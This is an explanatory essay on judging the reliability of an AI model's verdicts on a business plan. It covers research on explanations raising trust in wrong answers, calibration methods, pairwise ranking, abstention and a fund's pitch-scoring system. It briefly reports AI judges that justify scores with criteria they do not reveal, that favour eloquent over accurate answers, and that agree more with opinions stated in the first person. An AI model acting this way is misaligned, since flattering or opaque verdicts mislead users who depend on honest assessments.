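People have the same weakness. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), human evaluators who were given separate criteria for judging AI answers often confused correctness with relevance or consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on how well an answer read. A bank manager may also turn down a loan for reasons he doesn't mention or doesn't notice.

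The woman has little chance of detecting any of this. Marioriyad and colleagues found the effect of the dates by swapping labels on hundreds of pairs, but she has only one reply. Occasionally she could tell from the reason that the standard is wrong. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models chose eloquent answers over more accurate ones and justified this by praising the style. If the assistant gave her loan application a high score because it was "beautifully written", she could see that a bank would want something else.

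But a reason can be useful to her even if it had no effect on the score. If page 4 implies £720 a day and page 7 assumes £900, her plan has a fault, regardless of how the assistant arrived at its 5. Hidden criteria are a problem for what she has to take on trust, such as the 4 for her forecast. The objection is strong against using reasons to support the score, but much weaker against reasons she can confirm herself.

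### Whether reasons help people judge

Experiments support the claim that reasons make wrong answers more convincing, but the size of the effect varies. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

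| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a lay user needs. Participants often agreed with wrong answers even without explanations or sources because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

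Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. The participants had finished high school, and they judged an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. There were five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

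| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures are more favorable to explanations. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation.

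Arguments for and against gave the lowest share, 40.9%. Only this kind of explanation clearly improved people's judgments on both measures, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a fall from 53% to 47% could easily be chance.

The effect can be larger when an explanation is meant to persuade. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), more than 200 participants reported trusting wrong answers with convincing explanations almost as much as right ones.

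Even when an assistant admits a limit, its reasons may still influence people. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information and knew the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its answer, and about 81% of the time when they also saw its reasoning, whether brief or long. The woman might likewise read that the assistant knows nothing about nearby shops, follow its careful discussion of her costs, and give too little weight to what she knows about the street.

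*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that doubt expressed in words can change how much people rely on an answer, but Kim and colleagues note that only some forms of it have helped people rely on the right answers.

People often don't check evidence even when they can. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which makes this close to a best case, because citations can raise trust even when they support an answer poorly. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matched each claim in an AI's answer to its evidence. The 26 participants said they trusted the AI less, but they didn't rely on it significantly less. Many were short of time and edited little, and a study this small could miss a moderate effect.

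Three of the wrong explanations that Kim and colleagues used contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Such contradictions reduced agreement from 83.3% to 69.7%, so most people still accepted the answer, although simple arithmetic or careful reading would have revealed the contradiction. The mismatch between £720 and £900 is just as easy to find, but the owner might well have missed it if the assistant hadn't pointed it out.

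Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, want to discourage people from asking AI models for reasons at all. They argue that displayed reasoning encourages people to defer to it because it resembles human thought. The warning is sensible for long passages of reasoning that a user can't assess, but it goes too far for page references and sums, which give her a way to disagree with the assistant. She could also ask for the best case against her plan, since arguments on both sides did at least as well as any other explanation in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.

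## Testing and calibrating the verdict

The assistant's reasons can help the woman with the bakery plan find its faults, but she can't learn from them how often a plan that scores an 8 is sound. The developer could find out by having the assistant score hundreds of plans and comparing the scores with lenders' decisions. The woman has only her own plan, but she can run smaller tests.

### Turning scores into frequencies

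The developer needs a labelled sample, which is a set of plans that each have a score from the assistant and a reference judgement. In a hypothetical example, the assistant scores 200 plans on which lenders have already decided.

| Assistant's score | Plans | Plans lenders backed | Share backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or below | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 7 | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| 8 | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| 9 or 10 | 30 | 16 | 53% |

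The assistant could now reply "lenders backed about a third of the plans that got this score" instead of "8 out of 10". She can understand that without knowing any of the lenders' criteria. The figures are rough, though. Only 90 plans scored an 8, so the true share backed at that score could plausibly be from 24% to 44%. Only 20 plans got the lowest scores, so the share there could be from 3% to 30%.

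A developer with few labelled plans can fit a curve instead of calculating a frequency for each score separately. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Isotonic regression requires only that a higher score never gets a lower frequency, so it can follow almost any rising pattern, including accidental ones. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), Platt scaling was the safest default, while isotonic regression overfitted when there were few distinct scores. An assistant that gives mostly 7s and 8s produces few distinct scores.

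A mapping corrects the level of the scores but can't make the assistant better at telling good work from bad. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) used workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The workers rated 61.1% of the responses in the test set at 7 or more out of 9, which meant acceptable without edits. Lyu and Thompson had 33 AI judges, each a model with a particular prompt or training, rate the same responses. All the judges ordered the responses better than chance, but the share they rated acceptable ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for a Llama model.

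Most of these judges were harsher than the workers, but most models in the peer-review studies were more generous than the reviewers. A mapping fitted to one kind of work may therefore not suit another.

After isotonic regression, the judges' average scores almost exactly matched the workers', but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. When Lyu and Thompson mapped the scores to the probability that a worker would accept a response, the predicted share of accepted responses was within 0.1 percentage points of the actual share. Predicting the same probability for every response did about as well. The 8.5% probably understates what the judges could detect, because only one worker rated each response and some of the variation must come from differences between workers.

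Any faults in the labels also carry over into the mapping. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that researchers often collect human ratings with vague instructions and inconsistent definitions. If the lenders in the sample turned down plans for poor reasons, a well-calibrated assistant would predict those refusals too.

Showing the assistant some marked examples is another way to correct marks that are too high or too low overall. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tried this with 275 physics essays in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. The examples brought the models' average marks close to the human average, but the models' agreement with human markers on which essays were better stayed near zero. To illustrate the problem, they describe five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives the same marks in reverse order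 gets the average and spread exactly right but the ranking completely wrong.

### A place among named plans

A percentile does not require expert labels. The developer collects a set of plans, has the assistant score them all under the same instructions, and reports what share of them scored below the user's plan. The developer should name the set, because "better than 60% of plans that first-time owners sent to a bank" and "better than 60% of plans on a website" are different results.

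In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), a model's scores for a set of academic articles had a median of 8.4 and a standard deviation of only 0.50. An author might feel proud of an 8.4 without knowing that half the articles scored at least that high.

Percentiles magnify small differences when scores are this close together. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random drop of 0.2 points would move an article from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. Ties also make percentiles less precise. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 232 conference papers from their abstracts, and 87 tied for the highest score. Their authors could learn only that their papers were in the top 38%.

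A percentile can also look precise when the assistant cannot judge the work. An assistant that scored plans at random would still put her plan at some percentile, so the developer has to check the ranking against a reference judgement as well.

### Comparing plans in pairs

The assistant could instead choose the better of two plans. Since the order of presentation can influence the choice, the developer should run each comparison both ways round. The Elo system, which comes from chess, turns many such results into ratings. Every plan starts with the same rating, and A's expected result against B is

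1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

After each comparison, plan A gains 32 × (actual result − expected result) points, where the actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the two plans have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. A plan rated 400 points above its opponent gains only 3 points if it wins but drops 29 if it loses.

In Huang and Zhou's study, direct scoring and pairwise comparison ranked papers about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.41 with the human scores. But of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, only 4.3% also got less than 6 from the model with direct scoring, compared with 66.4% when Elo ratings from pairwise comparison were stretched to the same ten-point scale.

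They then repeated the experiment on all 11,513 scored submissions and gave each method a cut-off that rejected the correct overall share of papers. Direct scoring now agreed with the human decisions slightly better than Elo did (kappa of 0.112 against 0.079) and needed about a quarter as many requests to the model. So the comparisons had mostly corrected where the scores fell, which a developer can do with fewer requests by moving the cut-off. Neither method did well, since a single human reviewer reached a kappa of 0.341 and rejecting every paper would have matched the human decisions more often than either method.

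GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, but newer ones also gain little from comparisons. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports that comparing items in pairs instead of scoring them raised agreement with the order of human ratings from 68.3% to 70.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 68.5% to 70.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

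The gain can be much larger when a model's scores are bunched. One judge in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) scored descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings, and half the pairs tied. When it ranked the descriptions instead, almost no pairs tied.

Comparing two plans doesn't show whether either is good, so the developer should have the assistant compare hers with plans that banks have already judged. Learning that it preferred her plan to 12 of 20 funded plans would be useful to her, provided it also prefers funded plans to rejected ones.

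### Stated confidence, and when to give no verdict

An assistant can also attach a probability to its verdict, as in "I'm 90% sure a lender would back this". The developer can test the calibration of such statements on cases with known answers.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked models for the probability that an answer was correct in eight fields, including mathematics, coding and summarising. The eight small models in their main test had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%, so a user would have done better to ignore their stated confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232, only slightly better than that baseline.

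Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides the log odds by a number the developer fits to labelled cases. If the number is 2, a stated 90% becomes 75%, because odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 3 to 1. Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections on 24 answers from a different field or on 16 from the same field. The table shows how often the correction made the probabilities worse on new answers.

| Correction | Fitted in another field | Fitted in the same field |
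|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

Each test was small, with 24 new answers, but the pattern is bad for general assistants because a developer might calibrate an assistant's confidence on school essays and then let people rely on it for business plans. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no correction can guarantee calibrated probabilities in a new field without labels from that field or some assumption about how it relates to the original one.

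Developers can also estimate a model's confidence from its internal activity. In *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), a small program trained on this activity gave better-calibrated confidence estimates than the model did when asked for a figure. Users can't do this with a commercial assistant.

Calibrated confidence lets the assistant decline to judge when it would be wrong too often. *SCOPE* (2026) gives a procedure for comparisons between two items. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate and uses labelled cases to find how confident the model must be to stay within it. Below that level, the assistant gives no verdict. The error rate is guaranteed only if new requests resemble the labelled cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a second attempt at uncertain cases before the assistant abstains. Its error rate stayed within the target in every configuration tested, but the paper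 leaves graded and subjective evaluations, which include most requests to judge a plan, to future work.

To be 95% sure that no more than 10% of the assistant's accepted verdicts are wrong, a developer needs to check at least 29 of them against labels and find no mistakes, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. If the developer has no labelled bakery plans, the assistant should decline to give a score. It could still point out that page 4 of her plan contradicts page 7.

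### Ratings that code can only lower

Evidence about judging real businesses is scarce. Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, describe a system that a British fund manager, Sapphire Capital Partners, uses to screen young companies seeking investment. Founders send in a pitch deck, a set of slides that makes the case for the company, and the system scores it in five steps:

1. Software looks the company up in the public register, runs up to ten web searches and numbers the sources it finds.
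2. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rates the company from 0 to 100 on vision, market, finances, founders, traction (evidence of real demand) and differentiation. It cites the numbered sources and labels whether anything outside the deck supports each rating.
3. Code caps the ratings for market, finances, traction and differentiation if nothing outside the deck supports them. The cap is 78 for an early-stage company, 60 for a more established one and 70 if the stage is unknown.
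4. The same model reviews the ratings as a sceptic. The code accepts only reductions, of up to 20 points each.
5. Code calculates a weighted average, with a weight of 2 for founders, 1 for vision and 1.5 for each of the others.

Suppose the model rates an early-stage company 90 on everything, but the only evidence is the founder's own slides. After the caps, the overall score is (90 + 2 × 90 + 6 × 78) / 9 = 82, and the sceptic can reduce it further.

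Tang and Carson had records of 243 investments. The fund hadn't written off any of the 73 it had made in the previous two years, so a score that only tracked a company's age would have seemed to predict failure. They therefore used the 142 investments that were at least three years old, of which the fund had written off 43. The table shows how well each method's ranking matched the ranking by return. Return is what the fund had received plus the current value of its holding, divided by what it had invested. The last column shows the chance that a company the fund hadn't written off outscored one that it had.

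| Method | Rank correlation with return (95% interval) | Ranked a write-off lower |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 68% |
| Model with caps | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.52) | 68% |
| Model with sceptic | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.56) | 71% |
| Full system | 0.45 (0.32 to 0.57) | 71% |
| Share of factual ratings with outside support | 0.22 (0.05 to 0.37) | 61% |
| Sector, stage and size of first investment | 0.27 (0.11 to 0.43) | 64% |

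The intervals for the full system and the model alone overlap substantially, but both scored the same companies, so an unusual sample would affect both. The difference between the two systems' scores was 0.07, with an interval of 0.035 to 0.105, which is good evidence of a small improvement on these companies. Tang and Carson didn't make the same direct comparison with the simple statistical model in the last row, so they don't claim that the full system beats it.

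The caps contributed almost nothing to the ranking. Most of the gain came with the sceptic, and it isn't clear why. The rule that it could only lower ratings may have helped, but a second reading without that rule might have helped just as much by averaging out some of the randomness.

Hindsight is a more serious worry. The web searches had no date limit, the company register showed each company's current status, and the model's training ran to May 2026, after most of the outcomes. A search for a successful company finds years of press coverage that didn't exist when the company applied for money, and the register may show that a failed one has dissolved. The model found outside support for 64% of the factual ratings of companies that had more than doubled in value, but for only 38% of the ratings of write-offs. Either hindsight or real early success would produce that gap, and Tang and Carson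 say they can't tell which did.

The interval around the 0.45 accounts for chance in which companies were sampled, but not for evidence from the future. The comparison with the model alone could also be misleading, even though both versions saw the same evidence, because a sceptical second reading might benefit more from hindsight.

Other limits could push the result either way. The fund had already rejected the weakest applicants, which makes the remaining companies harder to tell apart. Many of the returns are the fund manager's own valuations, and the manager part-owns the system. Tang and Carson ran each version once per company, so they don't know how much a score would change on a second run.

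The citations still needed human checking. In a separate trial with 20 new applications, the sources fully supported 84% of the 240 cited claims, but 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. Analysts took an average of 19 minutes per application, including corrections, compared with 45 minutes without the system.

If an assistant could tell sound bakery plans from unsound ones as well as the full system apparently told survivors from write-offs, a favourable verdict would raise the chance that her plan is sound from 30% to about 45%, by the same arithmetic as for the peer-review results. That assumption is generous, since her assistant probably hasn't looked up her competitors or used a second model call to criticise its ratings.

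### Tests that don't require the standard

The woman can't build a labelled sample of 200 plans, but she can vary her own request and see what happens to the score.

She could start by submitting the plan as a stranger's, because assistants tend to agree more with opinions stated in the first person. In a new conversation, with memory of earlier ones turned off, she would write, "Someone has sent me this plan. How would a bank score it?" She could then submit it again as her own lifelong dream and disregard any extra points. If the scores match, the assistant may still be too generous to everybody.

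Repeating the same request in new conversations shows how much the score varies by chance. When Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini score papers three times, the runs agreed poorly, with a reliability of 0.417 on a scale where 1 is perfect. By the formula used earlier for human reviewers, an average of three runs would have a reliability of about 0.68. She should use an average, and ignore any difference between two versions that is no bigger than the differences between repeats. Repeating the request won't reveal a bias that affects every run.

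She can test whether the assistant responds to the content at all by giving it a damaged copy of her plan. She can do this without knowing what makes a plan good, as long as she knows how to make hers worse. She could raise the forecast from 180 customers a day to 900, or delete the rent from the costs, and keep the wording and layout the same. Spelling mistakes would be a poor choice, since an assistant could mark those down without understanding the business.

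Suppose she submits the original plan three times and the copy with no rent three times, each in a new conversation. If removing the rent made no difference and there were no ties, all three originals would outscore all three copies only 1 time in 20, so that result would be fairly good evidence that the assistant noticed the omission. If the copy also gets an 8, she has learned that the 8 doesn't depend on whether the plan includes rent. She learns more from this failure than from a pass, because an assistant that notices missing rent may still be unable to tell whether 180 customers is realistic.

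### Eight plans with known results

The most direct test is to mix her plan with others whose results she knows. Suppose a local business adviser gives her eight old plans for small food shops, four that succeeded and four that failed. She removes the names and dates, shuffles them and asks the assistant to pick the four most likely to succeed.

There are 70 ways to choose four plans out of eight:

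(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70

Only one of these is the correct four. A judge choosing at random would therefore sort the plans perfectly once in 70 tries, or 1.4% of the time. The table shows this judge's chance of each result.

| Successful plans among the four chosen | Ways | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 36 | 51.4% |
| 1 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.4% |

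A judge that cannot tell the plans apart would still get at least three out of four right about 24% of the time. With eight plans, only a perfect sort is strong evidence that the judge can distinguish them.

A useful judge would also usually fail to sort all eight plans perfectly. The full DealsFlow system ranked a survivor above a write-off 71% of the time. A judge that did as well with successful and failed plans, and whose scores followed bell curves, would sort all eight perfectly only about 9% of the time. So a perfect sort should raise her confidence in the assistant considerably, but an imperfect one shouldn't make her dismiss it.

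Using more plans makes the test much better. With ten successes and ten failures, a judge picking ten plans at random would include at least eight of the successes only 1.2% of the time. The assistant could therefore misjudge two plans in each group and still give slightly stronger evidence that it isn't guessing than if it had sorted eight plans perfectly.

If she includes her own plan and asks for a ranking of all nine, the other eight also serve as a small reference set for it. The 1-in-70 calculation still applies to the order of those eight. If the assistant ranks the four successes above the four failures and places her plan among the successes, she has a better reason for optimism than any single score could give her.

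But the assistant may recognise the old plans and remember what happened to the shops. Tang and Carson cite research in which hiding companies' names reduced this problem but didn't reliably remove it. Unpublished plans from an adviser's files are safer than famous examples from the internet. The plans that succeeded and those that failed should also be similar in length and polish, or the assistant could tell them apart by their writing.

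She also has to decide on the test in advance and count every attempt. If she tries five assistants that cannot tell the plans apart, there is about a 7% chance that at least one will sort all eight perfectly. Asking the same assistant again until it gets them right would not show that it can tell them apart.

Finally, luck may have decided some of the results, so an assistant that judged all eight plans correctly could still get the test wrong.
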